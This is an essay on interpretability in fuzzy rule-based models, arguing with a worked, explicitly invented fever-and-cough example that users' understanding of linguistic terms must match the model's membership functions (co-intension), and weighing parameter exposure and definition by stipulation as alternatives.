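# Shared meaning between people and a model's terms as a requirement for interpretability

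## How a fuzzy model uses words

A fuzzy model is a computer model that pairs rules in everyday words, such as "if temperature is high, then flu", with mathematical functions that turn those words into a calculation. Engineers use such models to control machines, sort cases into classes and predict quantities. Anyone who reads the rule about flu already has some sense of what counts as a high temperature, but the calculation uses a precise definition given by a formula. The word "high" in the rule could mean either what the reader understands by it or what the formula defines.

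Interpretability, a model's capacity to present its behaviour in a form people understand, depends on whether the model's terms match what people mean by them. A reader may understand every word of a rule and still misjudge how the model will treat a given patient. The same concern applies to neural networks, because researchers also label their internal parts with human words. Fuzzy models are easier to examine first because their words and formulas are both visible, so anyone can compare them.

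### Words as degrees

The mathematics comes from Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). Many of the classes people think with, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1, have no sharp criterion of membership. A fuzzy set is a class with a membership function that gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He described such a specification as "precise, albeit subjective". The function is exact, so a machine can compute with it, but it is one person's function, and someone else could give the number 10 a different degree without making a mathematical error.

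A degree of membership expresses how well a word fits a value, not a probability. If 38.55°C belongs to "high" to degree 0.55, that does not mean the patient has a 55% chance of a high temperature, because the temperature is already known. Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

Eight years later, Zadeh (1973) applied the idea to language in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, treating a word as the label of a fuzzy set and the set as the word's meaning. For example, he defined "several" over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, giving 5 and 6 a degree of 1, 4 and 7 a degree of 0.8, and 3 and 8 a degree of 0.5. A linguistic variable is a variable whose values are words or phrases of this kind, which are called its linguistic terms. Height is a linguistic variable when its values are "tall", "not tall" and "very tall" instead of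 numbers of centimetres.

### A model of fever and cough

A small invented model, with no medical authority, shows how the parts fit together. Its first input is body temperature, with three linguistic terms:

| Term | Degree of membership |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 up to 37°C, then a straight fall to 0 at 38°C |
| Raised | 0 up to 37°C, a straight rise to 1 at 38°C, a straight fall to 0 at 39°C |
| High | 0 up to 38°C, then a straight rise to 1 at 39°C, and 1 above that |

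These three fuzzy sets form the fuzzy partition of temperature, which is the collection of sets that interprets all the terms of that variable. At 38.55°C the degree of "high" is 38.55 − 38 = 0.55, the degree of "raised" is 39 − 38.55 = 0.45, and the degree of "normal" is 0. The model keeps both nonzero degrees, so it represents the patient's temperature as a little more "high" than "raised".

The second input is the severity of a cough, a number x from 0 to 10. The term "present" has degree x/10 and the term "absent" has degree 1 − x/10. The formula for "absent" is Zadeh's rule for "not", which subtracts a degree from 1, so "absent" here amounts to "not present". Four rules connect the two inputs to a diagnosis:

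1. If temperature is high and cough is present, then flu.
2. If temperature is high and cough is absent, then flu.
3. If temperature is raised, then cold.
4. If temperature is normal, then healthy.

The rules, together with the fuzzy sets and operators that compute them, make up a fuzzy rule base. The rules do not yet determine a diagnosis. Hüllermeier (2017) explains in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* that a modeller who starts from informal rules must assign a fuzzy set to every term, pick mathematical operators for "and" and "then", choose an inference procedure (the recipe that combines the rules into an output), and decide how ordinary numbers enter and leave the calculation. Inference can be very simple for a model that sorts cases into classes. The computer works out how strongly each rule applies and picks the class whose rule applies most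 strongly.

Suppose a patient has a temperature of 38.55°C and a cough of severity 8, and "and" means the smaller of two degrees, as Zadeh proposed. Rule 1 applies to the degree min(0.55, 0.8) = 0.55, and rule 2 to the degree min(0.55, 0.2) = 0.2. Rule 3 has only one condition and applies to the degree 0.45. Rule 4 does not apply. Rule 1 applies to the highest degree, so the output is flu.

The minimum is not the only candidate for "and". Zadeh's 1965 paper also defines a product of fuzzy sets, which multiplies the degrees, and notes that the product never exceeds the minimum. For most patients the choice makes no difference to the diagnosis. For a patient at 38.55°C with a middling cough of severity 5, it does:

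| Rule | "And" as minimum | "And" as product |
|---|---|---|
| High and present, then flu | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| High and absent, then flu | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Raised, then cold | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Normal, then healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Flu | Cold |

The four sentences are the same in both columns, but the arithmetic behind the word "and" has changed, which is the only difference and one that a printout of the rules would not show.

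### Words above, functions below

A fuzzy model has two levels, as Alonso, Castiello and Mencar describe in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*. The upper level holds the rules, with their linguistic terms and connecting words. The lower level holds the membership functions and operators, which give those terms and connecting words their meaning in the calculation. The output depends on both levels, because the rules determine which terms lead to which conclusion, and the functions and operators determine how strongly each rule applies to a given case. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues make the same division in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, separating a model's knowledge into a "rule base" of sentences and a "data base" of terms and their functions.

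A loose mapping from words to functions connects the levels. As Alonso and colleagues note, a modeller may in principle map any term to any fuzzy set, provided that the same term always gets the same set. Operators leave less room, since a function for "and" has to satisfy certain constraints. If a programmer replaced "high" with "purple" in rules 1 and 2, every diagnosis would stay the same, because the computer uses the label only to pick out a function. People need more from the label because they draw conclusions from the word itself, which the modeller took from their language for that purpose.

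So the same rules have two meanings. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, call one the explicit semantics, which is the meaning that the membership functions and operators give the terms in the calculation. In the fever model, the explicit semantics of "high" is the line that climbs from 38°C to 39°C. The other, the implicit semantics, is what a reader takes the same terms and rules to mean. In a companion paper of the same year, *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension*, they attribute the implicit semantics to the users who read the rules. They call its closeness to the explicit semantics co-intension and make it a necessary condition for interpretability.

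Rules 1 and 2 show how a reader's understanding of the words can differ from the model's use of them. Flu follows from a high temperature with a cough and also from a high temperature without one, so a reader will probably conclude that the cough makes no difference once the temperature is high. If the model computes "and" as the minimum, this reader predicts its output correctly at 38.55°C, where flu always has support of at least 0.5 and cold has 0.45. If the model computes "and" as the product, the output at that temperature is cold for any cough severity between about 1.8 and 8.2, and flu only when the cough is nearly absent or severe. The reader makes no mistake in English or logic but mispredicts the output in that range because the wording of the rules does not show the multiplication.

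The implicit semantics are harder to inspect directly than the explicit semantics. We can read the formula for "high" in a file, but we would have to find out from a nurse what he or she understands by the word, and Mencar and colleagues acknowledge that users' knowledge is hard to draw out. Nurses may also differ in how they understand the word.

### Easy to read, hard to understand

The two meanings correspond to two qualities of a model, readability and comprehensibility. Readability is how easily people can take in a model's description, given its size and structure. Alonso and colleagues trace it to the limits of human short-term memory, which make a long list of rules tiring whatever the rules are about. Comprehensibility is how well a reader's understanding of the description matches what the model does.

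The fever model does well on readability. It has two inputs, five terms and four rules, none with more than two conditions, and an adult can read it in half a minute. Changing the version of "and" affects the model's comprehensibility, as in the case of the patient with the middling cough, but not its readability, because the sentences stay the same. A model can also be comprehensible but hard to read. If it had three hundred rules in which every word meant exactly what a doctor would take it to mean, the doctor could trust any single rule but could not keep them all in mind.

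A fuzzy model's rule base can quickly become unmanageable as inputs are added. If each input has three terms and every combination needs a rule, three inputs require 27 rules and ten require 59,049. Researchers therefore naturally worked first on keeping rule bases small, and size is also easy to measure. *Fingrams* (2013), a paper that proposes maps of which rules apply at the same time, reports that many authors had by then offered criteria and measures for readability but had usually neglected comprehensibility, because it involves aspects of human reasoning that are very hard to formalise.

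### From experts' rules to fitted rules

For the first twenty-five years, few people in the field asked whether the words meant the same to the reader as in the calculation, and reasonably so, because people wrote the rules themselves. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1975, reprinted in 1999) describes one of the founding applications, in which a human operator stated rules of thumb for running a model steam engine and fuzzy logic converted them into an automatic controller. The words came first, and the functions were an attempt to capture what the operator meant by them. Alonso and colleagues date this phase of the field's history from 1965 to about 1990 and say that researchers then assumed interpretability was an intrinsic property of fuzzy systems, and few wrote about it.

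Writing rules by hand was slow. Hüllermeier gives a textile industry example in which an expert described how the colour yield of polyester depends on dye concentration, temperature and time. One rule was, in effect, that a high temperature with a low concentration gives a medium yield. Eight rules were enough for the three inputs. But the expert also had to supply every fuzzy set, and if the finished model didn't behave as desired, it was awkward to fix because sets, rules and operators interact in ways that are hard to predict.

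During the 1990s researchers therefore turned to algorithms that extract fuzzy models from data. The procedure resembles statistical regression. Given a few thousand measurements of inputs and outputs, the algorithm searches for rules and membership functions whose combined output is close to the measured output. In mixed methods, an expert writes the sentences and the algorithm adjusts only the numbers behind them.

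The mixed methods show the problem most clearly. Suppose an algorithm adjusts the fever model to a clinic's records and makes the fewest errors when "high" starts to rise at 36.8°C and reaches 1 at 37.4°C. A patient at 37.2°C now has a "high" temperature to the degree 0.67. The wording of the rules has not changed, and the model is more accurate on the clinic's records, but few readers would guess that "high" now covers people whom most would call well.

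Casillas and colleagues describe "approximate" fuzzy systems, in which each rule has its own fuzzy sets instead of using a shared list of terms. One rule's counterpart to "high" might begin at 37.9°C and another's at 38.4°C. The extra freedom makes the model more accurate, but in their judgement nobody can interpret the resulting fuzzy sets.

Hüllermeier goes further and calls it a myth that fuzzy models built from data by algorithms are interpretable. An algorithm tunes the sets to predict well, regardless of whether they fit the meaning of any word. The sets also depend on a random sample, so another sample would have produced different sets, and a few outliers can shift a whole partition. Even where a label seems to fit, different users may not interpret it the same way. He attributes these problems to a change in people's role from producing the model to consuming it. An expert who writes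 a model gets something close to what she had in mind, but a user who receives a fitted one has no such assurance. Hüllermeier does not measure how often the labels fail to match the fitted sets. His arguments do shift the burden of proof to those who claim that rules are easier to understand than formulas, a belief he says had been taken for granted.

According to Alonso and colleagues, researchers after 2000 tried to combine expert knowledge with data, and they stated constraints that a fuzzy set should satisfy before anyone names it. *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, by Mencar and Castiello, notes that learning from data is now the usual way to obtain a fuzzy model. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, by Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), repeats the warning that came with this approach, that fuzzy sets do not by themselves guarantee interpretability.

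The designer of a fitted fuzzy model can show users the membership functions beside the rules, which Hüllermeier fears may overload them with technical detail, or show only the words and trust that each label suits its fuzzy set.

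## What co-intension means

Co-intension is how close a model's meaning for its terms is to a reader's. The name comes from an old distinction in logic between a term's intension, which is what it means, and its extension, which is what it applies to. The usual example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, is the planet Venus. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same extension, because both refer to Venus, but they differ in intension. A person can understand both phrases and still learn something on hearing that the morning star is the evening star.

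On the standard view, a term's intension determines its extension. Once we know what "taller than two metres" means, the facts about people's heights determine who belongs to the class. Two terms that apply to different things must therefore differ in meaning. Extension does not determine intension, however, because terms that apply to the same things can still differ in meaning, as the Venus example shows.

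A fuzzy set is an extension, the set of things a term applies to, in which membership comes in degrees. The fever model's function for "high" contains nothing about why anyone cares whether a temperature is high. Mathematics mostly leaves out this kind of meaning. We write 1 + 4 = 2 + 3 because both sides equal five, even though they are different sums. Anyone who compares a formula with a word therefore has to decide how much of the word's meaning should count.

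### Making a vague word precise

*Is there a need for fuzzy logic?* (Zadeh, 2008) treats that comparison as part of a general account of how people make vague expressions exact. Zadeh calls this operation precisiation. It turns an object p (the precisiend) into an object p* (the precisiand) that is more precisely defined in some specified sense. In the fever model, "high" is the precisiend, and the line that climbs from 38°C to 39°C is one possible precisiand.

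Zadeh can call fuzzy logic "a precise logic of imprecision" because he separates precision of value from precision of meaning. "Between 38 and 39°C" is imprecise in value because it doesn't give the patient's exact temperature, but it is precise in meaning because anyone can tell which readings satisfy it. "High" is imprecise in both ways. A membership function makes the meaning of "high" exact but leaves the value imprecise, since a nurse who reports a "high" temperature still hasn't told us the reading.

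Human-oriented precisiation of meaning uses ordinary language, while machine-oriented precisiation uses mathematics. Zadeh's example of the human-oriented kind is a dictionary definition, in which the word is the precisiend and the definition is the precisiand. (The article's abstract reverses the two terms, apparently by mistake.) A human-oriented precisiand of "high temperature" might be "a body temperature well above what is usual in a healthy person". That would help someone learning English, but a fuzzy model needs the formula.

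For the machine-oriented kind, Zadeh translates statements into generalised constraints, written "X isr R", where X is a variable, R is the relation that constrains it, and r marks the sort of constraint. When r is blank the constraint concerns possibility, and when r is p it concerns probability. "The temperature is high" becomes "X is R", where X is the patient's temperature and R is the fuzzy set for "high". The degrees in that set express how possible each temperature is, given the statement. The modeller has to choose both the set and the sort of constraint. Treating the degrees as probabilities would mistranslate the sentence, even if the curve for "high" were a good one.

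Co-intension is Zadeh's term for how good such a translation is. He defines it as "a qualitative measure of the proximity of meanings" of precisiend and precisiand, and he calls a precisiand co-intensive if its meaning is close to that of the original. An exact definition isn't necessarily co-intensive. "High means above 30°C" is exact, but it makes almost every living patient's temperature high. "High means 38°C or more" is much closer, but its sharp cutoff makes 38°C high and 37.9°C not high, which is probably not what most people mean by the word. Zadeh claims that fuzzy logic is especially good at co-intensive precisiation, and he wants to use it to define scientific concepts and to formalise fields such as law, economics and medicine.

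### From words to models

Zadeh's article also defines co-intension for models, and Alonso and Mencar quote this definition as their starting point in *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*. A model is co-intensive if its input/output relation is close to that of the thing it models. This definition compares extensions, because it depends only on whether the same inputs lead to similar outputs. It also doesn't involve a reader, so a neural network that reproduced a clinic's diagnoses almost perfectly would be highly co-intensive with the clinic even if nobody understood the network.

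*Interpretability Assessment of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2009) applied the idea to fuzzy modelling within a year, and two papers from 2011 gave it the form that later authors repeat. In that form, Mencar and colleagues measure a model's interpretability by how close its explicit semantics is to its implicit semantics. This compares the model with its reader instead of with the thing being modelled. Accuracy and interpretability are therefore separate questions, which they were not in Zadeh's version for models.

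Alonso and colleagues compare a formula with a thought through the word they share. In their account, a concept is a mental representation that lets people draw appropriate inferences about the things they meet. Concepts help determine how a person behaves, much as fuzzy sets help determine how a model behaves. "High" names both the nurse's concept and the fever model's function, and through that word each refers to a class of things in the world. The concept and the function are co-intensive if those classes are similar. When Alonso and colleagues describe how to assess a model, they count two different concepts as co-intensive if both refer "almost to the same entities".

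They also write that the use of a common term assures the possibility of similar reference. That is true only in a weak sense. We know from a shared word which concept to compare with which fuzzy set, but sharing the word doesn't make the two alike. The clinic's refitted "high", which starts to rise at 36.8°C, has the same label as the original function but covers many more patients.

The same comparison applies above the level of single words. According to Alonso and colleagues, the relation among the fuzzy sets in a fuzzy partition has to be co-intensive with the relation among the concepts. Everyone takes "raised" to lie between "normal" and "high", so the three functions should lie in that order too. Researchers have formalized several conditions of this sort. For a whole rule base, the comparison is with what a reader concludes from all the rules together. Mencar and colleagues approach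 this through the logical view, which assumes that readers treat fuzzy rules as ordinary logical statements.

Co-intension is a matter of degree in both Zadeh's account and the 2011 papers, but practice has often been cruder. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a review that repeats the 2011 definition, describes work on fuzzy models in which a rule base is either interpretable or not, depending on whether it meets conditions fixed in advance.

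### An overlap worked by hand

A small calculation shows what it means for a model's "high" and a user's "high" to cover similar things. Suppose a user rates how well the word fits each of five temperatures. The table compares her ratings with the fever model's function and with a version of that function that an algorithm has tuned to fit some data.

| Temperature | User's "high" | Model's "high" | Tuned "high" |
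|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5°C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 38°C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 38.5°C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 39°C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare two columns, take the smaller of the two degrees at each temperature and add these up, then do the same with the larger degrees, and divide the first total by the second. Identical columns give 1, and columns that never apply to the same temperature give 0. For the user and the model, the calculation is:

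(0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6

For the user and the tuned version, it is:

(0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1 / 3.5 ≈ 0.29

An overlap of 0.6 leaves room for wrong predictions. If we interpolate the user's degrees linearly between the five temperatures, a patient's temperature of 38.3°C is "high" to degree 0.8 for the user, so she will expect the model to answer "flu". The model gives that temperature 0.3 for "high" and 0.7 for "raised", so it outputs "cold".

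The tuned version is much worse. Its curve is identical to the one for "raised" in the fever model, so the algorithm has in effect given "high" the meaning of "raised". The user regards 39°C as a perfectly clear case of high temperature, but its tuned degree is 0. If the other two terms keep their old functions, no rule applies to a patient at that temperature.

This ratio only illustrates co-intension, which the field does not define this way. Its value depends heavily on which temperatures are included. If we add 39.5°C and 40°C, where the user and the original model both give 1 and the tuned version gives 0, the original's overlap rises to 0.78 and the tuned version's falls to 0.18. If we keep only the three lowest temperatures, the original scores 0 and the tuned version 0.33, so the ranking reverses. A clinic would have to decide which patients matter for the comparison before it could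 learn much from the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't show how two meanings differ. Suppose a "high" starts at 38.5°C and reaches 0.75 at 39°C. Its overlap with the user's "high" is 0.3, about the same as the tuned version's, but it still rises with temperature, so a reader could at least rely on a hotter patient being no less "high" than a cooler one.

Of the measures Alonso and colleagues describe, the GM3M index is the closest to this calculation. It is the geometric mean of three metrics, which measure how far a tuned function has moved from its initial position, how much its shape has changed, and how similar its area is to the original's. The index compares the tuned function only with the one the designer began with and doesn't involve users, so a designer who began with a poor function for "high" and never changed it would get a perfect score.

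### What a test by extension leaves out

Zadeh's definition of co-intension for words is about closeness of meaning. A test of whether two terms apply to nearly the same things, such as the overlap, compares only their extensions, even if it is called "co-intension".

Suppose a model has a term "feverish" that it computes from pulse rate alone. In a clinic where the patients with a fast pulse are exactly those with a fever, the term applies to the same patients a nurse would call feverish, so the overlap is 1. The nurse would still misunderstand the model. She would expect the term not to apply to a healthy man who has just run up the stairs, or to a patient whose temperature has been brought down by a drug but whose pulse is still fast, yet the model would label both feverish.

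Testing on the man from the stairs would expose the difference, so a test by extension gets better as the cases become more varied. Logicians often represent an intension as a rule that fixes a term's extension in every possible situation. If an intension is only that rule, a test with enough variety would miss nothing. But a clinic's records never contain every possible situation, and the situations missing when an algorithm learns from those records are also missing when people test it.

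More variety would not help with a word's other associations. Alonso and colleagues define a concept partly by the inferences it supports, and a nurse who hears "high temperature" may infer that the patient has an infection, needs fluids and should have another reading in an hour. A membership function supports none of these inferences. If they are part of the word's meaning, the fever model's "high" can cover the same temperatures as the nurse's but can never match its full meaning. Requiring shared meaning is realistic only if most of these associations are left out, which is a good reason to fall back on extension.

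Another reason is that we can ask a nurse how well "high" fits 38.3°C but cannot inspect her concept. A failed comparison shows that a label is bad, because a difference in extension implies a difference in meaning, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the label is good, as the pulse example shows.

*Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* objects to comparing the model with the user. It argues that existing studies have mainly looked at the relation between the two, and it proposes to ground interpretability in the relation between the parts of a fuzzy system and the parts of the real world that the system is about. The objection has some merit. Suppose a ward's only thermometer reads a degree and a half too low. Its nurses have come to call a reading of 37°C "high", and an algorithm has fitted the same function from the same readings.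 The nurses and the model agree completely, and both would mislead a doctor who arrived with a working thermometer. But the nurses would still understand the model. Co-intension between model and reader bears on whether users understand a model's words, which is a separate question from whether those words are true to the world.

### Michalski's postulate

The demand that a learned model resemble a human description is older than the word "co-intension". Michalski (1983), in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, described learning from examples as a search through symbolic descriptions, starting from observations such as a teacher's examples of a concept. Under his comprehensibility postulate, the results should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. Each component should be a single chunk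 of information that people can interpret directly in natural language, and the description should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts.

Alonso and Mencar point out that Michalski did not have fuzzy sets in mind. Still, a term such as "high", defined by a function, fits his last requirement well. Alonso and colleagues read the postulate as a statement of co-intension for the model as a whole. Strictly, only the word "semantically" concerns co-intension. The requirements for similar structure and single chunks have more to do with readability, so the postulate covers both.

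Alonso and Mencar point out that a designer cannot satisfy the postulate just by picking labels from an approved vocabulary. The labels have to stand for what they call information granules, which are groups of data that belong together because they are similar or close, and those granules have to correspond to concepts that people can form. A hospital could give every fitted fuzzy set a respectable clinical name and still fail the postulate if the sets did not match such concepts.

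Taken literally, the postulate may require too much. A description similar to one an expert might have produced sounds like what experts already think, and one reason to learn a model from data is to find out something they don't. Alonso and colleagues themselves say an advantage of interpretable models is that an expert can easily check whether the rules express new and interesting relations. Co-intension between terms allows for such rules. The rule "if temperature is normal and cough is absent, then flu" would astonish a doctor, but if its words mean what she takes them to mean, she can tell exactly what is surprising about it and look for patients who would refute it.

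The postulate also uses a human expert as its standard, whereas the 2011 definition refers to whoever reads the model, so a model can meet one but not the other. If a cardiologist and a patient understand "high blood pressure" differently, a model whose term matches the cardiologist's meaning would do well under Michalski's standard but might still mislead the patient.

### Why a model would need co-intension

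Mencar and colleagues infer that interpretability requires co-intension from the fact that a model's wording already has a meaning for its readers. Alonso and Mencar supply most of the intermediate steps. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is interpretable if people can understand its behaviour from its description.
2. The description has to consist of symbols, because people need symbols to communicate information.
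3. The symbols in a fuzzy model are words of a natural language, and these already have a meaning that speakers share and that depends partly on context.
4. Readers use that meaning to work out what the model will do.
5. What the model actually does depends on its membership functions and operators.
6. If the readers' meaning and the model's meaning are far apart, readers will draw wrong conclusions about the model.
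7. Therefore a model is interpretable only if the two meanings are close.

Alonso and Mencar assume that everyone who speaks a language shares the implicit semantics of its terms, but people may well differ over where "high" begins, and surveys can measure by how much. If they do differ, no single function can match everyone's meaning, and interpretability has to be judged relative to a particular reader. A model could then be interpretable to one nurse and less so to her colleague. The argument still holds with this change, but a designer could not certify a model once for all its users.

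The argument also assumes that readers have only the words to rely on. A reader who could see and follow the formula for "high" might ignore her own sense of the word and predict every output correctly. Mencar and colleagues could answer that she has understood the formula but learned nothing from the word, since the label "purple" would have worked just as well. That seems right, but it shows only that co-intension is necessary for understanding a model through its words. Anyone who would call a model interpretable because an engineer can trace its calculations will reject the opening definition.

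A mismatch in meaning does not always lead to a mistake. The user's "high" and the fever model's "high" differ between 37.5°C and 39°C but agree above that. Staff at a clinic that saw only patients above 39°C would predict the diagnosis correctly every time and never notice the difference. How close the meanings must be depends on which cases come up and how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Alonso and Mencar require that the implicit semantics "highly matches" the explicit semantics, but they give no figure.

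With these limits, the argument is good. If people learn about a model only from its words, and those words mean something quite different in the calculation, any correct predictions they make will be partly luck. However, the argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often fitted models have bad labels or how often those labels mislead readers.

Papers do not always state clearly whether co-intension is necessary or sufficient for interpretability. Alonso and colleagues write that a fuzzy system counts as comprehensible "only when" the two semantics are co-intensive, which makes co-intension necessary. Alonso and Mencar write that results are interpretable "if" the semantics are co-intensive, and the 2019 review uses "when". Read literally, "if" would make co-intension sufficient, so a model would need only matching meanings to be interpretable.

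That stronger claim would conflict with the rest of the theory. Alonso and colleagues connect co-intension only with comprehensibility, and a model can still be hard to read even if all its words mean what its readers take them to mean. They also want as few rules as possible to apply to any one case, so that users can see what each contributes to the output. If forty rules each apply a little to the same patient, a doctor may understand all forty and still be unable to predict what the model will conclude.

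## Showing parameters and sharing meaning

Parameter exposure means showing users the numbers and formulas a model computes with, whether or not they come with words the users understand. For example, a designer who worries that readers will misunderstand "high" can print the formula that defines it. If this were enough to make a model interpretable, designers would not need to find out what "high" means to a nurse.

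### What the numbers give a reader

A full description of the fever model takes less than a page. It consists of the functions for the five terms, the four rules, the formula for "and", and the instruction to pick the class whose rule applies most strongly. A reader can use it to check by hand why a patient at 38.3°C gets the diagnosis "cold" and, with enough time, could in principle recompute the output for every patient.

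Showing a model's parameters settles disputes about what the model does, reveals choices that aren't clear from the wording, such as which version of "and" it uses, and lets an auditor who distrusts the designer's labels ignore them. But calculating the model's output from the parameters doesn't require knowing what any term means. Someone who knows no English could match "high" in a rule to "high" in the parameter table by the shape of the letters and get the same answer.

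*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it reaches a unique solution, and has little to do with words.

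Of these, only decomposability requires meaningful terms. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree node that corresponds to a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and notes that this requirement rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. If we renamed the fever model's inputs x1 and x2 and its terms A to E, a person could still simulate it, but its parts would no longer have an intuitive explanation.

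Later papers define these properties differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, counts a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, so the version with letters for names is neither. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's division but requires only that people can analyse a decomposable model's components independently. The version with letters could meet that requirement. A researcher who calls a model transparent may therefore mean that its terms are understandable or only that its arithmetic is short.

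In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present "in understandable terms to a human". A list of parameters meets this definition only if somebody can understand it. But "terms" could refer to a model's vocabulary or just to the manner of presentation, and the rest of the paper leaves both readings open. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and ask whether these should be raw inputs, typical examples, or derived features that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. They treat this as a matter for experiments and expect the answer to depend on which chunks a user already knows from experience.

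Their definition therefore includes the reader, as the co-intension definition does, but it doesn't require the model's words to match the reader's. In forward simulation, one of the tests they propose, a person is given an explanation and an input and has to work out the model's output. A patient reader could pass this test using only formulas.

### Swapping two names

A small change to the fever model shows what the parameters leave out. As Alonso and colleagues grant, the mapping from terms to fuzzy sets is in principle arbitrary. Suppose a programmer exchanges the names "raised" and "high" everywhere, both in the rules and in the table of functions. "Raised" now names the line that climbs from 38°C to 39°C, and "high" names the triangle that peaks at 38°C. The rule for "normal" stays as it was, and the other three become:

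1. If temperature is raised and cough is present, then flu.
2. If temperature is raised and cough is absent, then flu.
3. If temperature is high, then cold.

The computer does the same arithmetic as before, so every patient gets the same diagnosis. With "and" as the minimum, both versions give healthy below 37.5°C, cold between 37.5°C and 38.5°C, and flu above that, whatever the cough. Now take a reader whose own sense of the three words happens to match the original functions exactly, and who sees only the rules:

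| Temperature | Output of both versions | Prediction from the original rules | Prediction from the swapped rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2°C | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| 37.8°C | Cold | Cold | Flu |
| 38.2°C | Cold | Cold | Flu |
| 38.8°C | Flu | Flu | Cold |
| 39.5°C | Flu | Flu | Cold |

With the swapped rules she is wrong about every patient above 37.5°C, except at exactly 38.5°C, where flu and cold tie.

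Both versions use the same numbers and formulas, yet this reader understands one better than the other. Comprehensibility must therefore also depend on which name goes with which function. It depends on the reader too, because another reader may use the words differently. If a hospital's alarm scale ran from "normal" through "high" to "raised", with "raised" the most serious, the original rules would mislead its nurses and the swapped rules would suit them. Shared meaning is a relation between names, functions and readers, and the parameters supply only the functions.

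Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, call a fuzzy system interpretable if people can estimate its behaviour "by reading and understanding the rule base only". They say this depends on how terms are mapped to fuzzy sets, and it fails, for example, if a variable's "medium" lies below its "small". Requiring the terms to be in order would also catch the swap in the fever model, because "raised" should lie below "high". But it wouldn't catch every bad relabelling. If the programmer renamed "normal", "raised" and "high" as "low", "normal" and "raised", the order would be right, but 38°C would count as "normal".

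The relabelling thought experiment proves that rules can mislead even when the designer publishes every parameter, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Few programmers would swap two labels on purpose, but an algorithm that moves the functions without changing their labels can produce the same kind of mismatch without anyone noticing.

### Definition by stipulation

A mathematician might object to the swap because the reader in the table saw only the rules. Given the functions too, that reader could look up "raised", find the line from 38°C to 39°C, and correctly predict flu for the patient at 39.5°C. Mathematicians often give words new meanings this way. A "group" in algebra is anything that satisfies certain axioms, and a student can learn what follows from them without having shared any earlier meaning of "group" with the author. On this view, a printed membership function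 stipulates what "high" means in the model, and a careful reader needs nothing else.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) comes close to this position when it calls the interpretation of fuzzy sets "self-explanatory", on the grounds that membership functions define how much a value belongs to each set. The best example in favour of this position is in Hüllermeier's *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (2015). A rule fitted to a well-known dataset of iris flower measurements might contain the condition "petal length is medium". He argues that only a botanist could interpret this, whereas a printed interval from 3.5 to 5.1 is unambiguous.

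The objection is correct that a reader doesn't have to share the model's meanings before she starts. But once she accepts the definition, she means by "raised" what it means in the model, so the explicit and implicit semantics agree. This agreement is co-intension, and it comes from changing what the reader means by the word instead of changing the model. Stipulation is therefore one way to get shared meaning, and it works for as long as she keeps to the definition.

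A definition by parameters also has to start from words that people already share. The function for "high" is defined over body temperature in degrees Celsius, so a reader who took "temperature" to mean room temperature would enter the wrong number. Hüllermeier's interval has no unit, so a reader with a ruler needs to know that the lengths are in centimetres. The fever model doesn't define "flu". People usually agree more about the meanings of such words, as they do with centimetres, than about "high", but printing the parameters doesn't supply those meanings.

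### How far a definition carries

Looking up definitions takes more effort as the model grows. A triangular fuzzy set is defined by three numbers, so ten inputs with three terms each require 90 numbers. If every rule has its own fuzzy sets, fifty rules with four conditions each require 600, more than anyone could keep in mind while reading.

However, much of this burden doesn't come from stipulation, since fifty rules would be hard to take in anyway. Someone checking a single diagnosis can also look up the terms one rule at a time, without taking in all 600 numbers at once. Lipton similarly notes that the path to one prediction may be short even in a large decision tree. The time available matters too. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast bedside decisions, which people must understand quickly, with scientific work, where a user may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. A scientist with a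 small model can work quite comfortably from stipulated definitions, but a nurse with a queue of patients probably can't.

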